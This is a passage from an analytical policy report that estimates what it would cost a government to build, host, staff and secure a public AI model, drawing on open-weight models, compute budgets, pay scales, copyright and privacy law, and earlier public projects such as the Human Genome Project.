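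The cheapest strategy is to download an open-weight model, train it further on local languages and laws, and run it on government computers. Singapore did this with Alibaba's Qwen. The state avoids the cost of pretraining and gets most of the fallback it wants. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* why Chinese planners value the same arrangement. A closed domestic model would keep data inside the country, but its owner could cut off the service. An army or finance ministry that has the weights can work offline on classified data, and nobody can withdraw the model.

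Running Kimi K3 is still expensive. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), which is forty times as many as the larger Apertus model. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, so an operator has to spread it across many linked chips. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because the company had run short of computing capacity, according to Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026).

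The state also inherits decisions that it cannot examine. Developers of open-weight models usually withhold the training data, the rules for selecting it and the details of post-training. Tan and colleagues point out that outsiders can then only observe what the model does, and that developers have fixed much of what matters for safety before they release the weights. In Chinese models, some of these decisions are political. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* describes a degree of political discipline built into the weights. A ministry can retrain the model on subjects where it finds slanted answers, but slant may remain on subjects it didn't test. That risk may be tolerable in a model that translates tax letters, but it is much less so in one that advises diplomats or teaches history.

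Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects the influence to go further. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang's view that countries which adopt these models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. This is more a hope than a finding, and a state that holds the weights can reject the norms if it notices them.

### If the developers stop

A state that builds on downloaded weights depends on someone publishing the next set. Chinese developers are the main source. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to the site's figures as cited by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

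Chinese officials began discussing limits on their companies' most advanced models in the summer of 2026. At a roundtable in May, one scholar had proposed three tiers: a simple filing for basic models, security reviews for frontier ones, and little or no open release for the most sensitive. On 16 October two ministries published a draft that would add 14 technologies to China's list of banned exports and 26 to its list of restricted exports, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The draft covers large language models. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the controls would apply to transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad, and that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. This would be a problem for a government that wants independence, because it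 would keep the service that China can switch off and might lose the weights.

China has not yet stopped its developers from releasing open models. By 22 October two of them, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed the registration for open release, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Companies may also stop releasing open models for commercial reasons. Alibaba has kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sells access to it, and ByteDance also keeps its Doubao models closed.

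Existing copies would keep working but fall further behind the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later. If no better open-weight model appeared, it would be about 15 months behind by December 2027. By Raschka's figures, switching to the best American open-weight model in December 2026 would have meant losing about three months of progress. In either case, translation would be unaffected, but a general assistant or a price benchmark would suffer.

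### One fully open model near the frontier

As insurance against this, Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) propose in the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* white paper that governments ensure there is always at least one fully open model whose abilities approach those of the best private ones. Smaller specialised models would accompany this "capstone model". To sustain it, governments would have to invest together in open-source development, provide public computing power, and build up the staff and institutions to make and use the models. Sieker and colleagues care more about a lasting ability to build open models than about beating commercial laboratories.

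Full openness would solve the inspection problem that remains with downloaded weights. A public developer could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which a government adapting a finished model cannot do. But the proposal dates from May 2025, before models could build complete cyberattacks on their own. If "approaching" means within six months, a capstone model released in late 2026 would probably have some of GLM-5.3's abilities, and no one could recall it. As long as Chinese companies publish comparable weights, one more such model adds little risk. If they stop, the capstone becomes more useful but also more dangerous, because it might be the strongest model anyone can download. Governments could hold back the riskiest versions of the capstone, but then it would not be fully open.

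### Who runs the model?

Someone still has to run a model after its weights are published, so Tan and colleagues want public money to pay for inference, post-training and data as well as pretraining. They want institutions such as national laboratories, universities and public utilities to host the models. Shared hosting would also make it easier to learn from users. Closed companies see where their models fail and use that to improve the next version, but an open model's users are scattered across many hosts that rarely pool what they learn.

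The Public AI Inference Utility is a working example on a small scale. Its operator, Public AI, is the official deployer of Apertus outside Switzerland, and Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes the service:

1. The Swiss AI Initiative, which brings together two universities and the national supercomputing centre, trains the model and publishes the weights. It released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026.
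2. Public AI makes the model available as an online service the same day, so users need no chips of their own.
3. Members of the public type questions into a chat site. They can use the 8-billion-parameter version without logging in, and a separate chat offers the 70-billion-parameter one.
4. Developers connect their own software through a separate platform, or download the weights from Hugging Face and run them elsewhere.

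Anyone anywhere can therefore use it. The announcement does not name who supplies or pays for the computers, which is a serious omission for something presented as a utility. A cloud company that donates the chips can withdraw them, and if a government pays, its taxpayers may eventually object to subsidising users abroad.

Private hosts weaken the case for public inference. Fireworks, one such host, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues, about twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Popular open-weight models evidently have enough computing power. A fully open model for a small language might not, because few customers would pay to use it. Public money would make more difference hosting that model than hosting a popular one such as Kimi.

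## What would a frontier model cost a government?

When Schneier and Sanders first called for public models in 2023, they estimated that a competitive training run cost more than $100 million and thought a government could afford one. Epoch AI estimates that a leading run in 2025 cost almost five times as much, and leading developers now spend far more on the work around a run than on the run itself. The cost to a government would depend mostly on how far behind those developers it is willing to be.

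### From operations to dollars

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, as a rule of thumb, so a model of Apertus's size needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Two of the six are for prediction, in which the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. The other four are for working out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as prediction. Newer models often use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate then counts only those.

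Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its advertised peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, since it spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour per chip. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a unit of AI computing, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 25 per cent utilisation, the Apertus-sized run takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million at $2 an hour. Across the full range of assumptions, the cost runs from about $8 million to $35 million.

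The real run came close to this. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run took over 6 million GPU-hours on Alps, a Swiss national supercomputer whose chips are about as fast as H100s. That implies utilisation of just under 30 per cent. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would have cost about $12 million.

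### A run eighty times larger

The largest training run in Epoch AI's published overview is Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 80 times as many as Apertus. The table shows the Apertus run multiplied by 80 beside Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 4.

| | Apertus-sized run | Eighty times larger | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
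| Chip-hours | 6 million | 480 million | 246 million |
| Non-stop on 4,096 chips, the most the Swiss run used | 2 months | 13 years | 7 years |
| Non-stop on all 10,752 of Alps's main chips | 3 weeks | 5 years | 2.6 years |
| Cost at about $2 an hour | $12 million | $960 million | $490 million |

Simple multiplication gives about twice Epoch AI's figure. If Epoch AI is right, xAI's chips ran at about 57 per cent of the H100's peak 16-bit speed, nearly double the Swiss rate. xAI may have used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work, or run its cluster more efficiently. The estimate may also be wrong, since Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. A government's first attempt at this scale would probably cost closer to $960 million than to $490 million.

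A five-year training run would produce a hopelessly outdated model, because the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. To finish in 100 days instead, a government would need between 100,000 and 200,000 chips. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion. xAI's first large cluster, Colossus, had 200,000 chips by March 2025 and cost about $7 billion, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Renting would avoid that capital cost, but only if a cluster of that size were available.

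These simplified calculations assume H100-class chips throughout, although newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar. They also assume that 200,000 chips work together as smoothly as 4,096, although larger clusters have more breakdowns and more waiting. Extra compute also does not guarantee a proportionally better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies turned to training existing models to reason, which for a time brought comparable gains with a tiny fraction of the compute.

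Grok 4 probably no longer holds the record. In the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov estimates that a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, was trained with about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. The estimate is speculative because it relies on hardware limits and guesses about the model's design. If it is right, the training run was about 200 times the size of Apertus's and cost $1.3 billion to $2.5 billion on the assumptions above. *Sovereign by necessity* cites similar projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027.

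### The final run is a small part of the bill

Before the final training run, which produces the finished model, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 9.6 per cent of spending on research computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese companies. On those ratios, a government should budget between four and ten times the cost of its final run for research computing.

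*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, cites a much lower multiple, 1.2 to 4, from an earlier Epoch AI report. That range covers the development of one model, whereas the company figures also include everything else a laboratory tries. A government that builds a single modest model using published methods might manage with the lower multiple, though it may also have to pay for failed runs. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the Swiss project had to discard one run for its model's second version after setting a key parameter too high and accidentally leaving out much of the mathematics and code data.

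A developer's total computing bill can rise while its final training run shrinks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and was on course to spend about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but developing the model probably took more compute overall.

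Epoch AI has also broken down the total spending of three companies, using press reports for Anthropic and the companies' own stock market listing documents for the other two.

| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, six months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Running the models | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
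| Other | | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

By Denain and Wu's percentages, Z.ai spent only about $27 million on all its final training runs over a year, roughly twice what the main Apertus run would have cost at rental prices. Z.ai's GLM models have since come within months of the frontier. Most of the company's money went on experiments and staff, so a government that budgets only for the final run would leave out most of what made Z.ai competitive.

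Serving the public is a separate, open-ended cost. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on computing in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that about half of its capacity was used to answer requests from around a billion users. That is about $8 per user per year, so a public assistant with 10 million users would cost about $80 million a year to run. The cost per user varies widely, however, because someone who leaves AI agents working on software all day uses far more computing than someone who asks for a recipe.

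A company can charge its heavy users. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), and that income supports their next round of spending. A free public service, by contrast, gets more expensive as more people use it. *Buy versus Build* suggests that governments could recover some of the cost by charging businesses and high-volume users. It also notes that a government that uses AI heavily may eventually pay more for subscriptions than it would to maintain its own system.

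A government would also soon have to pay the full cost again. The Swiss released their second version ten months after the first, and stopped training its larger model early because they needed the chips for the next one. It therefore makes more sense to treat a public model as an annual expense, like a weather service, than as a one-off project.

### Public and company computers

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge laboratory. By March 2025 xAI's Colossus was more than 50 times as powerful. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the public share fell below 20 per cent. Their data cover only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, though they believe the distribution is broadly representative. The total computing power of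 public clusters still grew 1.8-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, but that of private ones grew 2.7-fold.

| Machine or fleet | Date | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay, France (AI section) | 2025 | 1,456 |
| Alps, Switzerland (main AI section) | 2025 | about 10,800 |
| Colossus 2, United States | August 2026 | 1.1 million |
| Anthropic, all sites | December 2025 | 1.2 million |
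| Google DeepMind, all sites | December 2025 | 1.6 million |
| OpenAI, all sites | December 2025 | 1.7 million |

The company totals are rough (Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million), but the gap between public and private computing is so wide that this hardly matters. *Apertus* (2025) places Alps among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, but that is true only in a ranking that relies on voluntary entries and measures high-precision arithmetic, which AI training rarely needs. Even El Capitan, the much larger machine that the US government built for nuclear weapons research, has only about 44,500 chips.

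Public supercomputers are also used for other work, such as climate and physics simulations. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the AI section of Jean Zay can supply up to 12.75 million GPU-hours a year to all French scientists. A training run the size of Apertus's would use nearly half of that. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, training Grok 4 would use the full supply for 19 years.

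### Chips, power and neighbours

Chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so a government that needed 200,000 would need only about 1 per cent of that total. But other buyers have already reserved much of the supply. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A new buyer would also be bidding against Anthropic, whose purchases are covered in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, which on its own would raise the cost of the Apertus-sized run from $12 million to about $16 million.

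Buyers in several dozen countries also need an American licence for the best chips. In September 2026, The Information reported that the Abu Dhabi company G42 was considering US ownership to protect its access to them. A country that gave up ownership of its AI company for that reason would have computing power but not sovereign AI. China's Huawei is the obvious alternative supplier, but it is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

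Power is a lesser problem for a modest project. *Sovereign by necessity* estimates that a 100,000-chip cluster needs 130 to 180 megawatts. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. The newest sites need several times that. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest in November 2026 as the 1,037-megawatt site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

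Companies have found ways around slow grid connections and permits. To power Colossus 2 in Memphis quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests xAI may have chosen the site to get faster approval. A government that claims to act in the public interest would find such a workaround harder to justify.

A government might also have to win over the people living near its data centre. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. A public data centre would need as much power as a private one of the same size, although residents might accept it more readily if they shared in its benefits. A national government may have the legal power to overrule a town, or public land to build on instead. But overriding a local vote would be a bad start for a programme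 meant to put AI under public control.

### Three budgets

The estimates below start from a different real developer for each level of ambition. They assume that the government rents its computing and pays $8 a year per user.

| Per year | Years behind | About a year behind | At the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Apertus | MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 |
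| Research and training compute | $14–48 million | $190–370 million | $20–25 billion |
| Staff and other costs | $10 million | $180–240 million | at least $3 billion |
| Serving the public | $8 million (1 million users) | $80 million (10 million users) | $400 million (50 million users) |
| Total | $30–70 million | $450–690 million | $23–28 billion |

**Years behind.** The compute line is the $12 million run multiplied by 1.2 to 4, and the staff line is 50 people at $200,000 each. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) gives similar figures for training alone. It estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a usable model for $8 million to $14 million on H100s, or $19 million to $32 million on the older A100 chips. Many governments already spend more than this on AI computing. Britain committed £225 million to a single AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI,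 in 2023, and Canada's sovereign computing strategy is worth 2 billion Canadian dollars over five years, or about US$290 million a year. A rich country that wants a translation model can therefore afford to build one.

The budget for a model about a year behind the frontier is about twice what Canada's strategy provides each year, and that strategy also has to supply computing to companies and researchers. The budget is still less than a tenth of the US National Science Foundation's 2024 budget of about $9 billion.

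But the estimate is probably too low. Chips cost more to rent than they did in 2025, and frontier models have advanced. MiniMax also had help that a public laboratory might not get. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, a practice called distillation. A public body would have trouble defending distillation if the supplier forbade it. An estimate of $1 billion a year would be safer, and a medium-sized country could afford that if AI were a high priority.

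Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion for the year. The compute line assumes that half of this spending goes to research and training, as it did at OpenAI in 2025. A government might need less if it built one model instead of a range of products, but at the frontier it would have no more advanced developer to copy.

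The total is about equal to NASA's 2024 budget of roughly $25 billion. That is less than half a per cent of US federal spending, but between a fifth and a quarter of Switzerland's federal budget. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing sites in February 2025, but at this rate the money would last about a year.

The budget would not stay at $25 billion either. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) notes that the capital that companies have committed to AI infrastructure over five years already exceeds the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last unless the whole economy accelerates dramatically. But if it continued for one more year, a parliament that had approved $25 billion would have to approve $100 billion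 in the next budget to keep up.

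## Can a government recruit, buy and manage well enough?

A government with $1 billion a year for AI would still have to hire people who can train a model, get chips running before they are out of date, obtain data lawfully and protect the weights from theft. The Competitive Enterprise Institute expects a government to fail at this. It cites, among other examples, the US tax agency, which recently needed billions of dollars to update its systems, partly to replace a programming language that hardly any company still uses. But old tax software is weak evidence about how a government would run a new AI laboratory, and there is more relevant evidence on each of the four tasks.

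### Hiring people who could work at Anthropic

Sitaraman and Pascal think investing in technical expertise would give the government "a more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood calls the claim "patently absurd" and asks whether people at Meta and OpenAI look affordable to a typical taxpayer. They disagree partly because Sitaraman and Pascal have in mind the consulting firms that governments now hire at high rates, while Lockwood is thinking of the leading AI laboratories.

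Pay at those laboratories is very high. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per person per month (Kabir, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, 2026). It had about 5,300 employees at the end of that quarter (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026). OpenAI's 110 employees in Britain cost an average of £2.3 million each in 2025 (Ingham, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, 2026).

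Public pay scales stop far below that. US law caps the ordinary federal scale at a rate for senior officials, which is $197,200 in NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), a schedule from the nuclear regulator. Senior scientists can earn a little more under OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026), from the federal personnel office. Even a Cabinet secretary's official rate is $253,100 in OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). In Britain, The Alan Turing Institute (2026), the national centre for AI and data science, advertised a defence research post in August for about £50,000.

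| Employer | Annual pay per person |
|---|---|
| US government, ordinary scale | up to $197,200 |
| US government, senior scientists | up to $228,000 |
| Anthropic, average of all staff | about $1.28 million |
| Alan Turing Institute, defence research post | £45,505–£51,241 |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff | mostly £65,000–£145,000 |
| OpenAI's UK arm, average of all staff | £794,000 in salary, £2.3 million in total |

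The company averages include salespeople and lawyers, so a leading researcher may well earn more than the average. Shares made up almost two thirds of OpenAI's staff costs in Britain, and a government has no shares to offer.

Governments can bend their own pay rules to some extent. The AI Security Institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to a normal civil service salary. In one vacancy, listed on IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, the top package is £145,000, made up of a £68,770 salary and a £76,230 allowance. This total is less than a fifth of the average salary at OpenAI's British arm, yet the institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist. So Sitaraman and Pascal are right that a mission attracts some very good people. But the institute tests other developers' models, and a team that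 trains its own would need dozens of scarce specialists at once.

American national laboratories avoid the civil service scale altogether. The arrangement works like this:

1. The government owns the site, the buildings and the equipment, and sets the programme of work.
2. It signs a contract with an operator, often a university or a non-profit organisation, to run the laboratory.
3. The operator employs the scientists, so federal pay grades and dismissal rules don't apply to them.
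4. The government reimburses the operator's approved costs, including salaries, and pays it a fee.

The government still limits how much it will reimburse for each contractor employee. The ceiling was $646,000 in 2024, though agency heads can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers. At that rate, 200 specialists would cost about $130 million a year, within the $180–240 million needed for staff and other costs on a model about a year behind the frontier. Each specialist would earn roughly half of Anthropic's average.

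Besides money, Lockwood's three conditions include a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. Lockwood thinks government rarely provides such a workplace because it moves by consensus and seldom removes people who do bad work. Using a contractor can fix some of this. Harvard's Ash Center also wants governments to train the civil servants they already have, but Lockwood expects people with newly valuable skills to leave, and some certainly would. Losing them matters less if their job is to adapt open-weight models, because more people can do that work. The claim that governments can afford the staff they need is probably strongest for these jobs.

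### Buying computers before they are obsolete

Epoch AI found that open-weight models took about four months on average to catch up with the leading closed ones, and the Swiss team replaced Apertus after ten months. Public supercomputers take far longer than that to be delivered.

| Machine | Start | In service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | Contract, August 2019 | January 2025 | 65 |
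| Frontier, United States | Contract, May 2019 | April 2023 | 47 |
| JUPITER, Germany | Choice of site, June 2022 | September 2025 | 39 |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | Announcement, September 2023 | July 2025 | 22 |

Counting one model generation every four months, about a dozen were released while Oak Ridge waited for Frontier, and five or six while Bristol waited for Isambard-AI. In 2024, xAI said it had built the first 100,000-chip stage of Colossus in 122 days. The 122 days exclude some of the planning, but planning can't explain a difference of years.

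Part of the delay arose because the laboratories ordered Frontier and El Capitan before the chips for them existed. Lockwood says such projects run late because first-of-a-kind technology is hard. Britain chose a design that Nvidia was already bringing to market and put it in prefabricated modules. A government that wants a standard AI cluster can do the same, and rent chips while it is being built.

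A government also doesn't need a new cluster for every model, because a cluster usually lasts about five years and can train several generations, each with better methods than the last. But if it buys all its chips at once, they will be old by the end of that time, so it would do better to buy a portion every year.

Annual purchases need steady funding. Lockwood, a former contractor at a government laboratory, asks what happens to a data center full of chips when Congress fails to pass a budget. In autumn 2025, much of the US government shut down for 43 days. A public cluster of 100,000 chips sitting idle for that long would have wasted about $206 million, at $2 per chip-hour. Congress could prevent this by approving money for several years at a time, and a contractor with cash in hand can keep going for a while, as Lockwood's employer did.

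A change of government can do more damage than a shutdown. In October 2023 British ministers promised a supercomputer in Edinburgh as part of an £800 million plan. The next government dropped it in August 2024, then revived it in June 2025 with up to £750 million.

### Would politics choose the sites?

The Competitive Enterprise Institute thinks legislators would fight to bring a public data centre to their districts, or to keep it out, and that the most powerful would win. It also thinks future administrations might insist on union workers or American-made equipment, as it says happened with the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. It expects a public data centre to cost more and take longer to build than a private one.

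More than two dozen US states competed to host the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, until the federal government chose Texas in 1988. The losing states then had less reason to pay for it. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after its estimated cost had risen above $11 billion and the government had spent about $2 billion.

Private data centres face political obstacles too. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of AI projects. Private builders also depend on political favours. Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) attributes the data centre boom to decisions about subsidies, taxes and deregulation, and AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists examples of government support, such as a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear plant for Microsoft's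 data centres. Both groups oppose the boom, but the loan is a matter of record.

This shows only that private building is political too. A better reply is that legislators can agree to limit their own influence over such decisions. When the United States needed to close military bases, which every district wanted to keep, Congress had an independent commission draw up a list and agreed to accept or reject the whole list. Five rounds between 1988 and 2005 closed hundreds of sites. A similar commission could choose data centre locations, or the government could expand laboratories it already owns. Federal facilities are generally exempt from state permits unless Congress decides otherwise, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*.

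The institute has a stronger point about conditions, because every condition takes time and a public laboratory that is trying to stay within a year of the frontier can accept only a few. Such rules needn't stop a project, though. The CHIPS Act programme asked companies seeking more than $150 million to submit a childcare plan, and the Taiwanese company TSMC still opened a subsidised factory in Arizona. Voters may even want conditions, since a say over how AI gets built is part of what public AI promises.

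### Data a public developer can use

Copyright law can treat some public developers better than companies. In the European Union, anyone may copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out in machine-readable form. Research organisations have a wider exception, which owners cannot opt out of, but it covers only scientific research. A university could argue that pretraining a research model qualifies. A ministry that runs a chatbot for the public probably couldn't, so it would have to leave out works from newspapers and other publishers that have opted out.

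American law is less settled. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Authors can sue the US government for compensation over copyright infringement but cannot get a court to stop the use, an unusual protection that also covers contractors who act with the government's consent. A federal laboratory might therefore have to pay for its data but would not have to withdraw its model, though it would have to justify to voters why it had taken their work.

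In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested how much performance a cautious developer would lose by training only on public-domain and openly licensed text. They gathered eight terabytes of it and trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size, then almost two years old. That would be good enough for many translation tasks but poor for a general assistant, though more money and careful filtering would presumably narrow the gap with newer models.

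Privacy law is stricter for governments than for companies. European companies that train on personal data scraped from the web usually claim a "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against people's rights. Public authorities can't use that justification for their official tasks. Their training must serve a task assigned to them by law, so a parliament may have to pass a statute before it starts, a step companies don't need. This takes time, but it also makes legislators decide openly what the model may learn from.

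The state does have records that companies lack or can't easily match. The Competitive Enterprise Institute concedes that government is "pretty good at collecting and distributing data". In the late 1980s, IBM researchers built a pioneering translation system from the debates of Canada's parliament, which exist in matching English and French versions. Countries with small languages could publish laws, court rulings and school materials in the same way. Past decisions on benefits or taxes would also make good private tests of a model.

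Confidential records are much riskier. British researchers trained a health model called Foresight on NHS data about 57 million people, with names and other identifying details removed. In 2025 NHS England paused the project after doctors' organisations objected that it used family doctors' records from a scheme for Covid research. The researchers were working inside a secure NHS system, so the problem was mainly one of permission. A model can also memorise parts of its training data, so a public developer should keep such records out of any model it intends to release.

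### Keeping the weights from a hostile state

A government that keeps a frontier model closed must prevent theft of its weights, which is much harder than only protecting published weights from tampering. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into a supplier, and sets out five levels of security. The first level stops amateurs, and the fifth would stop most attacks by the most capable states, but RAND thought reaching the fifth would take years and require help from national security agencies.

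To protect the weights from theft, the developer keeps very few copies, all on tightly controlled machines. It limits and monitors the people who can reach them, encrypts the weights even while chips are using them, and pays experts to attempt a break-in. It also restricts how much data can leave the building, which works because the files are so large.

A public service needs a much higher-capacity outgoing connection than a laboratory that serves only a few researchers, so a thief could copy a model's weights from it faster. A public assistant with 10 million users who each receive 1,000 tokens a day would send out 40 gigabytes of text a day, at about four bytes a token. If its connection could carry only that much, a thief who captured all of it would need 70 days to copy the weights of Kimi K3, which take up 2.8 terabytes. If people started using agents that wrote a hundred times as much,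 the connection would need a hundred times the capacity, and the theft would take 17 hours.

Sitaraman and Pascal say government is "generally quite good" at guarding dangerous secrets. Lockwood replies that private firms aren't allowed to compete in nuclear weapons, so the government naturally has the better record. The government's record is also mixed. In 2015 the federal personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken background-check data on 21.5 million people. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency in 2016 and 2017, and criminals and foreign states then used one of them in attacks around the world. Companies have failed too. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about its AI chips and systems.

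Public agencies are better at security that depends on state powers, such as vetting staff, using classified buildings and drawing on intelligence about who is planning an attack. Companies can pay security engineers more and replace weak systems faster. A public laboratory run by a contractor might combine these strengths, but vetting makes hiring harder, and a fully classified laboratory would lose many of the people it most needed. The AI Security Institute says the most demanding British clearance usually requires ten years of recent residence, and the clearances for American nuclear weapons work normally require citizenship. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that in 2022 people from China made up 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions, a slightly larger share than Americans.

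### Three earlier public projects

| | Fifth Generation Computer project | Human Genome Project | US nuclear weapons laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1982–1992 | 1990–2003 | Since 1943 |
| Aim | Japanese computers that reason with logic and understand language | Read all 3 billion letters of human DNA | Build the atomic bomb, then design and maintain the US arsenal |
| Budget | More than $400 million | About $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | About $2 billion for the wartime project; about $19 billion in 2024 for the whole weapons programme |
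| Outcome | Working prototypes, almost no commercial use | Finished two years early and under budget | A tested bomb in 27 months, and an arsenal maintained without test explosions since 1992 |

**The Fifth Generation project** came closest to public AI in its subject. Japan's trade ministry brought researchers from the country's electronics companies into a central institute and committed them to a single technical approach, logic programming on specially built parallel computers. They built the machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that customers had no reason to buy special ones, and in 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone who wanted it. The project still had some value because it trained many computer scientists.

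A public developer today has an easier start because it can copy methods that already work. It could still repeat the ministry's mistake if it committed to one chip or one kind of model for ten years. To guard against this, it can reconsider its methods every year and let the people who choose them drop a failing one without asking a minister.

**The Human Genome Project** is the best counterexample to Lockwood's claim that the US government innovates only where there is no commercial interest. In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would read the genome by 2001 for about $300 million, a tenth of the public budget. The public laboratories sped up, and both sides announced drafts in June 2000. The public laboratories put their results online within 24 hours, and Celera combined them with its own. The public project couldn't use Celera's data because the company was selling access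 to it.

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were public from the start. She found that Celera's temporary restrictions had reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent. A fully open AI model could bring similar benefits even if a private one is better. But the genome had a fixed end, so a slower project could still finish. The public project also started eight years before Celera, whereas a public AI laboratory would start late.

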